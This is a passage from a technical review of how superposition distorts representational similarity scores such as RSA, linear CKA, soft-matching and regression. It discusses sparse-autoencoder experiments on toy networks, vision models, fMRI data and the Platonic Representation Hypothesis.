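| Triangle system, and the same system rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle system and paired system | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.89 or 0.83 |
| The same two, with the triangle system's second neuron reversed in sign | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 or 0.83 |
| Features paired as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

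The neuron arrangement is which neurons respond to which features, and the feature geometry is the angles and lengths in G. Soft-matching depends on both, while RSA and linear CKA depend only on the geometry. A different arrangement therefore lowers RSA and linear CKA only if G also differs. In the first two rows, the arrangement differs but G is the same.

Reversing the sign of one neuron in the triangle system raises the soft-matching score from 0.08 to 0.79 and does not change the other scores. Longon and colleagues write that the soft-matching score is 1 when the neurons' weights differ only in order and sign. Under their formula, however, a neuron and its sign-reversed copy have a correlation of −1. This matters less in networks whose neurons cannot have negative activations, such as their toy models.

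The last row is the paper's example of two systems that group the same features differently. Each neuron carries two features with equal weights, and each feature feeds only one neuron, so the two features in a group have the same arrow and no decoder can tell them apart. The two systems combine different pairs of features, so the score of 0.50 partly reflects a real difference.

### Toy autoencoders with 64 features

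Longon and colleagues generated about ten million stimuli with 64 features each. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of being active, and active features took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress the features and reconstruct them. Errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the least important one. For each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random seed.

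When a network represents a feature, the length of that feature's weight vector is close to 1. The paper counts a feature as shared if the product of its weight vector's lengths in the two networks is at least 1, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. Larger networks shared more features, and the two 32-neuron networks both represented nearly all 64 features.

The two networks arranged their shared features differently across neurons. For each neuron, Longon and colleagues took its weights on the shared features and found the neuron in the other network whose weights correlated best with them. Almost all of these best correlations were below 0.5. This is good evidence that the neuron arrangements differ, but a rotated copy of a network could give similarly low correlations even though its G would be identical.

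They then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and scored similarity on the held-out 20 per cent of stimuli. Because the true features were known, they could check the SAEs directly, and in every network the latents correlated better with those features than the neurons did.

Soft-matching scores were much higher between latents than between neurons for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, the score between latents approached 1, the value expected for identical features. With 8 neurons, the score was lower between latents than between neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two smallest networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score correctly reflects that difference.

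Recovery was probably also harder in the smallest networks. On average, 6.4 of the 64 features are active at once, so k ln(n/k), a rough guide to the number of neurons needed for recovery, is about 15. Eight neurons is about half that number, 16 is just above it, and 32 is about double. The experiment cannot distinguish features that a network did not encode from features that it encoded but that were not recovered.

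Longon and colleagues controlled for the possibility that latents match better than neurons simply because there are more of them and they are mostly zero. They passed one network's activity through an SAE with random, untrained weights and compared the result with the other network's trained latents. The untrained SAE has the same number of latents and the same sparsity, so a gain beyond this control has to come from what the SAE learned.

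### Why regression can fall after recovery

Longon and colleagues also compared the toy networks using ridge regression, scoring predictions by their correlation with actual activity. Predicting one network's neurons from the other's latents generally worked better than predicting them from the other's neurons. Predicting latents from latents generally worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron networks, where it worked better.

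Regression should need an SAE for only one of the two systems. If the first system's latents equal the true features z, the second system's activity is A₂z, a linear function of those latents, so R² is 1 for any A₂ and any order of the latents. An R² of 1 shows only that the first system has all of the second system's features, and the first may also have features that the second lacks.

The algebra is only approximate for these toy networks because they apply a ReLU to the neurons, so the neurons' activity is not strictly linear in the features. For example, suppose a neuron has weight 1 for red and −1 for round, and each feature is independently present in 10 per cent of stimuli. The neuron responds only when red is present without round. Even a linear regression on the true features would predict its activity with an R² of only 0.90.

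Longon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results between latents. Errors from two imperfect SAEs may accumulate, and the longer lists of latents may contain spurious or redundant entries. A simple calculation shows that the accumulated errors are enough to produce the whole pattern.

Suppose each latent has a correlation of 0.65 with its true feature, and the errors of the two SAEs are independent. One system's latents then predict the other's neurons with a correlation of 0.65, but predict the other's latents with a correlation of only 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42, because those latents contain errors that can't be predicted from the first system. Regression between neurons falls between the two, with a correlation of √(16/64), or 0.50, for 64 white features randomly projected into 16 neurons.

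The same calculation explains why soft-matching can improve when regression does not. With those random projections, each neuron's best partner in the other system has an average correlation of only about 0.22, so even mediocre latents, which match at 0.42, are an improvement. The trained toy networks will have different values, but Longon and colleagues also argue qualitatively that soft-matching scores between neurons start so low that even imperfect recovery raises them.

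### Learned projections with 1,024 features

Liu and colleagues trained a different kind of network, which they call a supervised TopK SAE. It starts from the features, compresses them into m neurons, and recovers them:

ẑ = TopK(EDz)

Here D has m rows and replaces the projection matrix A, so the raw activations are y = Dz. Training minimizes the squared difference between z and ẑ, which requires knowing the true features. Unlike a random projection, D is trained together with a decoder that estimates z from y.

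Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features, with either 32 or 64 active at once, and trained on 8,192 stimuli for 200,000 steps. They averaged the results over 50 random seeds. To imitate the situation with a real network, they also trained unsupervised SAEs for a million steps, using only the neurons' activity. But they set the numbers of latents and active features to their correct values, which nobody knows for a real network.

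They plotted three curves of R² against the number of neurons. The raw curve, for one system's neurons predicting the other's, fell as compression increased. The supervised curve, for recovered features predicting the other system's neurons, stayed near 1 as long as there were enough neurons for sparse recovery. Under the same condition, the unsupervised curve lay between the two, close to the supervised one. All three fell when there were too few neurons for sparse recovery.

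The gap between the raw and supervised curves measures how much of the deflation a decoder trained on the true features can undo. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the supervised and unsupervised curves to having to find the features from activity alone, and they describe this gap as small when sparse recovery is possible.

The gap between the supervised and unsupervised scores may overstate how much is lost without supervision. As the paper describes them, the supervised score comes from predicting the other system's neurons, while the unsupervised score comes from comparing two sets of latents. If both kinds of SAE recovered each feature with an R² of 0.9 and independent errors, the supervised score would be 0.9 and the unsupervised score 0.81, so part of the gap would come from the choice of target.

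It is less clear how many neurons are enough. For 32 active features, the recovery scale k ln(n/k) is 111 neurons, but a decoder of this kind needs well over that. When 1,024 features pass through 111 neurons, the typical interference in each reading is at least half as large as the signal, whatever D and E the network learns. We estimate that TopK would then choose only about 15 of the 32 active features correctly. With 444 neurons, the interference could fall to a fifth of the signal, and TopK would choose about 31 correctly. A supervised score near 1 is therefore plausible at 444 neurons but not at 111.

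### What training does to G

Liu and colleagues introduced learned projections partly because independent Gaussian projections are a worst case. Training only partly addresses this problem, because all 1,024 features have the same statistics and the same weight in the training objective. If we swap two features' columns in D and their rows in E, the network performs equally well on average. Which feature gets which direction therefore depends almost entirely on the random seed.

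If we average over all possible assignments of features to directions, the expected raw R² is about m/n, the same as for random projections, or 0.11 with 111 neurons. Real features differ in frequency and importance and tend to occur together, any of which could make G more similar across two networks. The toy networks of Longon and colleagues had features of unequal importance, which favours keeping the same features in both networks, but the features occurred independently.

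Neither study scored its trained networks with RSA or linear CKA. Longon and colleagues used soft-matching, semi-matching and regression, and Liu and colleagues used only regression for their learned projections. A linear CKA of 1 would guarantee perfect regression, but R² between the raw activations of Liu and colleagues' networks was well below 1, so the networks' G matrices must differ and their linear CKA must also be below 1.

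How far linear CKA falls below 1 remains untested, but we can predict it with the same averaging over assignments. With m neurons and n interchangeable features, the expected linear CKA is at most about m/n, reaching that value when the trained directions interfere as little as possible. If they interfere as much as random directions do, it is m/(m + n + 1). For 111 neurons, both values are close to 0.1. For 444 neurons, where the decoder should recover almost every feature, linear CKA between the raw activations should be between about 0.30 and 0.43. Scoring the existing networks again would be enough to test this prediction.

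## Pretrained networks and brain recordings

The true features of networks trained on photographs or text are unknown, so researchers can only test a consequence of the theory. If two networks share features but pack them differently, replacing neurons with SAE latents should raise the similarity score. Longon and colleagues tested this on image networks and brain scans, and Liu and colleagues on two other image networks. Most of the scores rose, but an SAE can also raise a score even without superposition.

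### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and two of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The two copies of each network started from different random seeds. They then trained a separate TopK SAE on each of two layers, one intermediate and one deep, in every copy, and compared the copies on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Each layer produces activity at many positions. For ResNet50 they kept only the activity at the centre of the image, and for ViT-B/16 only the activity at the position used for classification.

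The soft-matching score, which pairs units one by one, was higher between latents than between neurons at ResNet50's deep layer and at both layers of ViT-B/16. In ViT-B/16, the gain was larger at the deeper layer. At ResNet50's intermediate layer, the score was lower between latents than between neurons.

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are easier to store in superposition. The intermediate layer of ResNet50 may have simpler features that need little disentangling, so the errors an SAE introduces would outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but width might also explain the ResNet50 result, since the intermediate layer has 128 neurons at each position and the deep one has 512. In the toy networks, the score also fell for the smallest size and rose for the larger ones. Width can't explain the pattern in ViT-B/16, where both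 layers have 768 neurons.

A second weakness of the soft-matching results is that rotating the neuron axes also lowers the score. If two copies of a network encoded the same perpendicular features along different axes, their SAEs could find those features and raise the score even though neither copy had compressed anything.

Rotation is a more likely explanation for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet50. In ResNet50, a ReLU acts separately on each of the neurons that the SAEs used, so the network's computation depends on the neuron axes. The ViT-B/16 activity comes from a block's output, which the network adds to its residual stream, the running total that later blocks read and add to. In vision transformers, no such non-linear function acts on the individual neurons of the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) makes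 the same point about language models.

Regression provides better evidence, because rotating the predictor's neurons doesn't change how well a linear map can predict from them. Longon and colleagues fitted ridge regressions between the same pairs of networks and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One copy's latents generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than the first copy's neurons did, an improvement that rotation can't explain.

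However, predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Accumulated errors from two imperfect SAEs could explain this, as they could in the toy networks. The SAEs could also have picked out different features in the two copies, which would cause the same drop. We can't tell which happened without knowing the true features.

### Predicting brain scans

Brain recordings are usually too small to train an SAE on. Regression requires recovered features only in the system used to make predictions, so Longon and colleagues could replace a network's neurons with SAE latents and leave the brain data unchanged. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They analysed data from the four people who had seen each of 10,000 images three times, and averaged each person's three responses to each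 image. The responses came from 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in the higher-level ventral stream, a part of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects. A voxel is a small block of tissue whose signal reflects the combined activity of many neurons.

They used late layers from publicly available versions of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 as predictors. In subject 1, using latents instead of neurons improved the prediction by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for ViT-B/16. They report highly consistent patterns in the other three people, subjects 2, 5 and 7, but give percentages only for subject 1.

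They divided every score by the subject's mean noise ceiling, which estimates how well a perfect model could do given that a person's response to the same image varies between viewings. The paper doesn't give the ceiling's value, but the percentages don't depend on it, since the same number divides the scores before and after. If every voxel's correlation rose by the same proportion, the explained variance rose by about 30 per cent for ResNet50 and 7 per cent for ViT-B/16.

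Gains of this size are compatible with either slight compression that an SAE undoes almost perfectly or strong compression that it undoes badly. For white features and random projections, perfect recovery of the predictor's features multiplies the correlation by √(n/m), where n is the number of features and m the number of neurons. A gain of 13.9 per cent then corresponds to 1.3 features per neuron, and a gain of 3.5 per cent to 1.07. But if the SAE's latents had a correlation of only 0.57 with the true features, the 13.9 per cent gain would correspond to four features per neuron.

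The difference between the two networks is also hard to explain by compression. If each ImageNet category counts as a feature, as classes did in Stevinson and colleagues' analysis, ViT-B/16 has at least 1,000 features for the 768 neurons in its late layer. ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in the layer used here, enough to give each category its own direction at right angles to the others. By this crude count, ViT-B/16 should gain more from an SAE, but ResNet50 gained more. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of compression. The count doesn't refute the superposition account, though, because the networks certainly encode more than the categories.

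The strongest point in favour of these results is that the SAEs weren't trained on any brain data, so they can't have learned latents specifically to predict voxels. Longon and colleagues suggest that the recovered features are closer to the brain's own features than the network's neurons are. A less interesting possible explanation is that the latents outnumber the neurons and are non-linear functions of them, so a linear regression on latents can fit relationships that one on neurons can't.

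The regressions between networks again used SAEs with random weights as a control. Untrained latents may preserve less of the original activity than trained ones, so beating them is a fairly easy test. A harder test would compare the SAE with an autoencoder that has as many hidden units and the same reconstruction error, but no sparsity. If that autoencoder's hidden units predicted the voxels as well as the SAE latents did, the gain would not come from recovering sparse features.

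### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues compared layers of two vision transformers: DINO, trained on unlabeled images, and CLIP, trained to match images with captions. They recorded each layer's activity for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For every pair of layers, they trained two TopK SAEs, each with 64 active latents and twice as many latents as neurons.

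They then used ordinary linear regression to predict one layer from the other, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on the test images. They predicted both the second layer's raw activity and the SAE's reconstruction of it, once from neurons and once from latents. Predictions from latents scored higher than predictions from neurons, which they describe as consistent with superposition in real systems.

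The paper reports 630 pairs of layers and 1,260 data points, one per pair for each direction of prediction. It doesn't break the pairs down by network, but many of them appear to lie within a single network. The experiment used two sets of activity from each block of CLIP and one from each block of DINO. If each network has 12 blocks, that makes 36 sets, which can form exactly 630 pairs. Of these, 288 would pair DINO with CLIP and 342 would compare a network with itself.

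The abstract says that the result also extends to language models. The experiments cover only image encoders, as the paper's discussion acknowledges.

### What the joint training objective does

The two SAEs in each pair were not trained separately. Let yₐ and y_b be the activity of the two layers, E the encoders and D the decoders. Liu and colleagues minimized the sum of four squared errors, one for each choice of i and j from a and b:

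‖yᵢ − Dᵢ TopK(Eⱼyⱼ)‖²

The term measures how well an SAE reconstructs its own layer when i and j are the same, and how well the latents computed from one layer predict the activity of the other when i and j differ. Half of the objective therefore trains each encoder to predict the other layer. The final comparison is between a non-linear predictor that was trained on the target's activity and a linear regression on neurons.

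For example, suppose the first system has one neuron for red and one for round, each with value 1 if its feature is present and −1 if it is absent. All four combinations are equally common. The second system has a single neuron, with value 1 if both features are present or both are absent, and −1 otherwise. Linear regression cannot predict the second system from the first, so R² is 0, even though neither system is in superposition.

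Now we give the pair an SAE with k = 2 and four latents, twice as many as the first system has neurons. The latents could stand for the four combinations of features: red and round, red only, round only, and neither. For any stimulus, the latent that matches on both features has a value of 1, the two that match on one have 0, and the one that matches on neither has −1. TopK keeps the matching latent and one of the zeros, which has no effect. These latents reconstruct the first system perfectly, and a linear regression on them predicts the second system perfectly, so R² rises from 0 to 1 even though there was no superposition to undo.

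Another set of latents, standing for red, not red, round and not round, would reconstruct the first system equally well, with two active for every stimulus. A linear regression on these latents predicts nothing about the second system. An SAE trained only on the first system could learn either set, because both give zero reconstruction error. The joint objective favours the combinations because only they predict the second system.

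Undoing superposition also takes a non-linear decoder, so the theory predicts a gain like the one Liu and colleagues found. But a gain will also appear wherever one layer depends non-linearly on the other. Such dependence is especially likely between two layers of the same network, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one through non-linear steps. A jointly trained SAE could raise the score simply by approximating those steps.

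The reconstructed targets make the comparison even harder to interpret. A reconstruction leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture, which is probably the hardest part to predict. For example, suppose the SAE captures 80 per cent of the target's variance, and the rest is uncorrelated with the captured part. If the other layer's latents predict 60 per cent of the target's variance, all of it within the captured part, R² is 0.60 for the raw target and 0.75 for the reconstruction. Scores for raw targets are therefore better evidence about the networks.

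### Which controls would help

The simplest control is to remove the two terms that predict the other layer, train each SAE on its own layer, and repeat the regression. If the gain came from learning to predict the target, most of it should disappear. Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs separately on two copies of the same network, and latents still generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than neurons did. So a gain doesn't require joint training, at least between such copies, but joint training could still account for much of the gain between DINO and CLIP.

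Another option is to keep the joint training but test the latents on a third network that was not used in it. Latents that capture features DINO encodes should help predict any network that shares those features, while latents that only fit DINO to CLIP should be less useful for a different target.

As a control, researchers could also train an ordinary non-linear predictor with as many hidden units as the SAE has latents but no sparsity. If the SAE did clearly better, that would show that sparsity matters, as the superposition account requires, but equal performance would be ambiguous because an ordinary network can also learn to decode sparse features.

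Finally, Liu and colleagues could apply the whole procedure to artificial systems with as many neurons as features, such as the red and round example. They showed that their method detects superposition when it is present, but not how often it gives a similar result when superposition is absent. We would need to know this to interpret the gain between DINO and CLIP.

### Whether SAE latents are the right features

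Even a separately trained SAE may not find the features that a network uses. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs might construct new representations instead of recovering existing ones. They cite two 2025 papers, "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" by Paulo and Belrose and "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" by Leask and colleagues. Canonical units would be a single correct list of features that every good SAE finds.

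In the red and round example, one SAE could learn the four combinations and another could learn red, not red, round and not round. Both would reconstruct the activity of the same two neurons without error, but by our calculation, the best one-to-one matching between their latents has an average correlation of only 0.58. A soft-matching score of 0.58 between the latents of two networks could therefore come from SAEs that divided identical activity in different ways.

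Researchers can measure this effect by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer and matching their latents. The resulting score is a practical ceiling for comparisons between networks. If two SAEs on one layer score 0.6, a score of 0.55 between two networks is close to the practical maximum.

Regression from latents to neurons is less sensitive to the problem because it doesn't require the latents to correspond one to one. In the example, both sets of latents predict the first system's neurons perfectly. The gains in predicting neurons and voxels are therefore more trustworthy than the soft-matching results, but less informative about which features two systems share.

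Liu and colleagues' joint objective hides the instability without solving it. Both encoders share one set of latents, and training pushes them to give each latent the same meaning, so a match between them is not evidence that the same features would emerge from each network independently.

Unstable SAEs also make it hard to measure the feature overlap u, because the feature counts depend on how the SAEs divide up the activity. For example, two networks might share one feature out of two if the SAEs have separate latents for red and round, but none if the latents represent combinations.

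### Are real networks and brains in superposition?

If we count each token as a feature, a language model has superposition at its input by design. The smallest GPT-2 assigns a vector of 768 numbers to each of 50,257 tokens. Exactly one token is present at each position, so the features are as sparse as possible. We can infer little from this about later layers, where the features are whatever the network has learned to compute.

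For those layers, the usual evidence of superposition is that single neurons respond to many unrelated things. Besides rotation, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives two other explanations: the network may represent features non-linearly, or it may build its responses compositionally without separate features. In either case, y = Az would be the wrong model, and the formulas for deflation wouldn't apply.

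An SAE with more latents than neurons isn't proof of superposition either, even if it reconstructs the activity perfectly. The researcher chooses the number of latents, and the example above has four latents for two features in two neurons. Better evidence would be that different SAEs reliably find the same features, that these features outnumber the neurons, and that the network uses them. If it does, changing one feature in the activity should change the network's output in the expected way.

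de Varda and colleagues provide a useful warning about how much rotation alone can explain. They tested how well single units in 12 language models matched linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of a word. A rotation chosen to maximize the match raised the scores far above those of the original neurons. A single rotation shared by all 16 of their tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. Much of the apparent mixing in these neurons therefore came from the choice of axes. The result doesn't count against superposition, though, because the tasks involve only 23 variables, and each model has hundreds of neurons or more. Even a model with far more features than neurons could have 23 that are nearly perpendicular.

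There is less evidence of superposition in brains. Longon and colleagues call it uncertain whether brains exhibit it, though they note that methods similar to SAEs have found interpretable population codes in brain data. fMRI alone can't settle the question, because a voxel combines the activity of many neurons and would mix features even if each neuron responded to only one.

### Do different systems pack features differently?

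Superposition lowers RSA and linear CKA scores only if the two systems have different feature Gram matrices. Liu and colleagues assume that separate systems probably have dissimilar projections, but several studies of individual neurons suggest that the projections of trained systems are at least partly alike.

Khosla and Williams used soft-matching to distinguish between two hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, networks learn the same geometry but orient it randomly relative to their neurons. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, individual neurons also develop similar responses across networks. They found that the neurons of image networks matched better than chance, even when the networks differed in design or training data. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report that representational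 axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense.

*Contravariance Theory* attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. For example, many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular orientation. Units with similar responses appear in the early layers of image networks, although the networks are not trained to produce them.

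de Varda and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They gave the models 627 sentences and matched each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in another, using separate sentences to choose the match and to score it. They then rotated the first model's axes at random, which preserves all distances between responses, and repeated the matching. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

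| Comparison | Original neurons | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M with other models, average | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Language models with human fMRI, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Language models with human fMRI, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The scores in the table are average correlations. The drops are small, but they occurred for all 12 pairs of models and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. Two copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds had the highest score of any pair, 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for other pairs. In a separate analysis of five sizes of Pythia, the advantage of the original neurons was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014 by the end, so it is mostly learned. de Varda and colleagues suggest that one cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each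 weight separately.

Rotation lowered the matching score in every comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the independent Gaussian projections used in the simulations. Randomly rotating a Gaussian projection matrix produces another matrix with the same distribution, so under that model rotation shouldn't lower the score on average.

Shared axes don't guarantee similar Gram matrices, however. Suppose two systems each store the same 1,000 white features in 500 neurons, with two equally weighted features per neuron, and each system pairs the features at random. A neuron's best match in the other system will usually have a correlation of 0.50, because the two neurons share one of their two features. We calculate that a random rotation lowers the best match to about 0.10, so the axes clearly matter here. But linear CKA is still heavily deflated at about 0.50, though less than with Gaussian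 projections, where it is 0.33.

The evidence for shared axes is also strongest in the kinds of systems that most of the SAE experiments used. According to de Varda and colleagues, the neurons of image networks and sensory brain areas come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that networks converge on similar arrangements of features in superposition. If image networks do, deflation between them should be milder than the simulations suggest, and some of the gain from SAEs must come from something else.

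None of these experiments directly measured how strongly the interference between features is correlated across two systems, which is the quantity that matters for RSA and linear CKA. Researchers could estimate it by training SAEs separately on two networks and keeping only the latents that match well. They would then calculate the cosines between those latents' decoder directions within each network, and correlate the two sets of cosines. Lee and colleagues did much the same with token vectors, and Stevinson and colleagues with class directions, but in both cases the features were known in advance. For learned features in the middle layers, the accuracy of the estimate would be limited by how well the SAEs recover those features.

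## Choosing and reading a similarity score

Researchers disagree about what a similarity score should measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald et al., 2024) benchmarks 24 scores and defines similarity in six ways, because no general ground truth exists. One of its tests checks whether a score can separate groups of networks that learned to rely on different features. The groups differ in training data but not in width, so the test doesn't show whether compression distorts the score.

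For networks in superposition, the two main candidates for what to measure are the features that both systems contain and what a linear readout can get from each system.

### Shared features or shared readouts

Liu and colleagues argue that to measure how far two networks' features overlap, we should first recover the features and then compare them. Longon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for scores that map one network's neurons to another's. The best argument for this view comes from Liu and colleagues' simulations, where pairs of networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. If we want to know whether two networks have both learned to detect wheels, the answer shouldn't depend on how wide their layers are.

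A similarity measure can go further and ignore the form of the representation entirely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input. The triangle and paired systems meet this definition if each stimulus contains exactly one of red, round and moving, with value 1, because every response then identifies the feature. But so do a photograph and any reversible scrambling of its pixels. Comparing features is more demanding, since both systems must store the same variables in a form that a sparse decoder can recover.

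*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the strongest case for linear scores. Suppose a readout neuron must reproduce a target t, a list with one number per stimulus. We choose its weights to align its output with t as closely as possible, while penalizing the squared size of the weights. The best weights are proportional to Yt, so the readout's output is proportional to YᵀYt, or Kt. The inner product between the outputs from two systems is tᵀK₁K₂t. Averaging this over targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance gives tr(K₁K₂), the numerator of linear CKA, and normalizing it gives CKA exactly. So linear CKA measures how closely readouts from two systems agree when they have learned the same tasks, averaged over many tasks.

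For example, suppose the features are white and the task is to detect red. The readout from the triangle system responds to red, round and moving with 1, −0.5 and −0.5, while the readout from the paired system responds with 1, −1 and 0. The cosine between these two sets of responses is 0.87. It is also 0.87 when the task is to detect round, and 0.82 when the task is to detect moving. A single cosine computed over the responses from all three tasks is 0.84, which is the linear CKA of the two systems.

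The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of neurons, and neuroscientists often treat linear decodability as a sign of what the next brain area can easily use. If a similarity score is meant to compare what a linear readout can recover, interference is a real difference between systems rather than a flaw in the measurement. When two systems randomly pack 1,000 white features into 100 neurons, the best linear readout recovers only a tenth of the features' variance from either system, and mostly a different tenth from each, so a CKA of 0.09 accurately describes how little the two readouts overlap.

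The argument has three limits. First, it averages over every possible target, including arbitrary ones that no later layer needs. Harvey and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of relevant tasks instead. Second, the penalty on weights favours directions with high variance, so CKA can be low even when ordinary regression could read every feature perfectly from both systems, as in the earlier example with duplicated neurons. Third, the argument considers only a single linear step, but later layers can do more than that.

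The two views conflict only if one score must serve every purpose. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams argues that regression and geometric scores measure different things, and recommends reporting several scores.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Would readouts that learned the same tasks from two systems respond alike? | Linear CKA, or RSA on inner products |
| Can a linear map reconstruct one system's activity from the other's? | Regression, in both directions |
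| Do the systems contain the same features, however they pack them? | Regression from recovered features, or matching of recovered features |
| Do individual neurons correspond? | Soft-matching |

### Do larger networks look more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that as vision and language models grow, they measure distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. Their main evidence was a neighbour score. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, and counted how many matched. The trend was much weaker with CKA, and they called it "a very weak trend" (quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

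Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike because they compress their features less. The formula for random projections shows how this could work. If two networks each pack the same 10,000 white features into 1,000 neurons, linear CKA is 0.09, and with 4,000 neurons it is 0.29. The score triples although the networks share no additional features. This assumes that larger networks don't also store more features, since with 40,000 features in 4,000 neurons, CKA is 0.09 again.

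Part of the trend could also be an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out that wider layers have higher CKA by chance when there are few stimuli, and that deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. To correct for both, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and pick the highest score again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

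Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this calibration. The neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on their overall geometry.

Liu and colleagues consider this result consistent with their explanation, because they expect linear projections to distort global distances while preserving local neighbourhoods. We think it is evidence against that explanation, because less compression should raise CKA itself, and calibration should not remove that rise. We calculate that the rescaled score is close to the stimulus-corrected CKA for a single pair of layers with equal effective dimensionality, so the rescaled score should still rise from 0.09 to 0.29 in the example above.

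Random projections preserve neighbourhoods only if neighbours are much closer together than other stimuli. For 1,024 stimuli with 1,000 white Gaussian features in 100 neurons, we estimate that two systems share about 2 per cent of each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 1 per cent by chance. If the stimuli instead came in tight groups of eleven, the systems would share nearly all of them. But two networks with different features could also share these neighbours if both kept the groups apart, so agreement on neighbours is not evidence of superposition.

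Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. The average CKA after shuffling is √(γ₁γ₂)/(d − 1), where d is the number of stimuli and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two layers' activity on those stimuli. The layer pair with the highest chance level tends to determine the threshold for the highest score, even though a different pair may have the highest real score.

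For example, suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model has a higher best score, 0.36, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.25, so its calibrated score is only 0.15.

Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models by averaging the rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA with each of 17 vision models.

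| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. In comparisons of fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of CKA's trend in any of the four families. Calibration also barely changed the trends of stimulus-corrected CKA, whose chance level is zero for every layer.

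This doesn't establish global convergence either. The comparison had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The result also depends on how the researcher prepares the activity. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each response to the same length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

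Agreement on neighbours is also modest in absolute terms. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models was 0.091 for 256 images and 0.0085 for 16,384. These overlaps are about 2 and 14 times chance, but more than 99 per cent of neighbours in the larger set still don't match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour scores and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them doesn't show that convergence is only local.

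To find out why larger networks look more alike, researchers would need to measure several things as size increases. The table shows what we would expect if there were only one cause.

| Cause of a rising raw CKA | Stimulus-corrected CKA, fixed layers | Overlap of recovered features | Correlation of interference between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chance similarity | flat | flat | flat |
| Less compression | rises | flat | flat |
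| More shared features | rises | rises | flat |
| More similar packing | rises | flat | rises |

SAEs may recover features better from less compressed layers, which would make the overlap seem to rise. Researchers can check for this by training two SAEs on the same layer at each size and seeing whether their agreement also rises.

A simpler test doesn't require an SAE. We score a random subset of the larger network's neurons, with as many neurons as the smaller network has. If the projections are random and both networks have the same features, the subset should score the same as the smaller network. If it scores higher, width alone doesn't explain the difference. A lower score would be inconclusive, because trained neurons work together and a random subset may be worse than a network trained at that width.

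### When shared categories raise the score

Compression can hide similarities between networks, but CKA can also overstate how similar they are. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to the ICLR 2026 Re-Align Challenge, argues that when stimuli span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both networks separate those categories.

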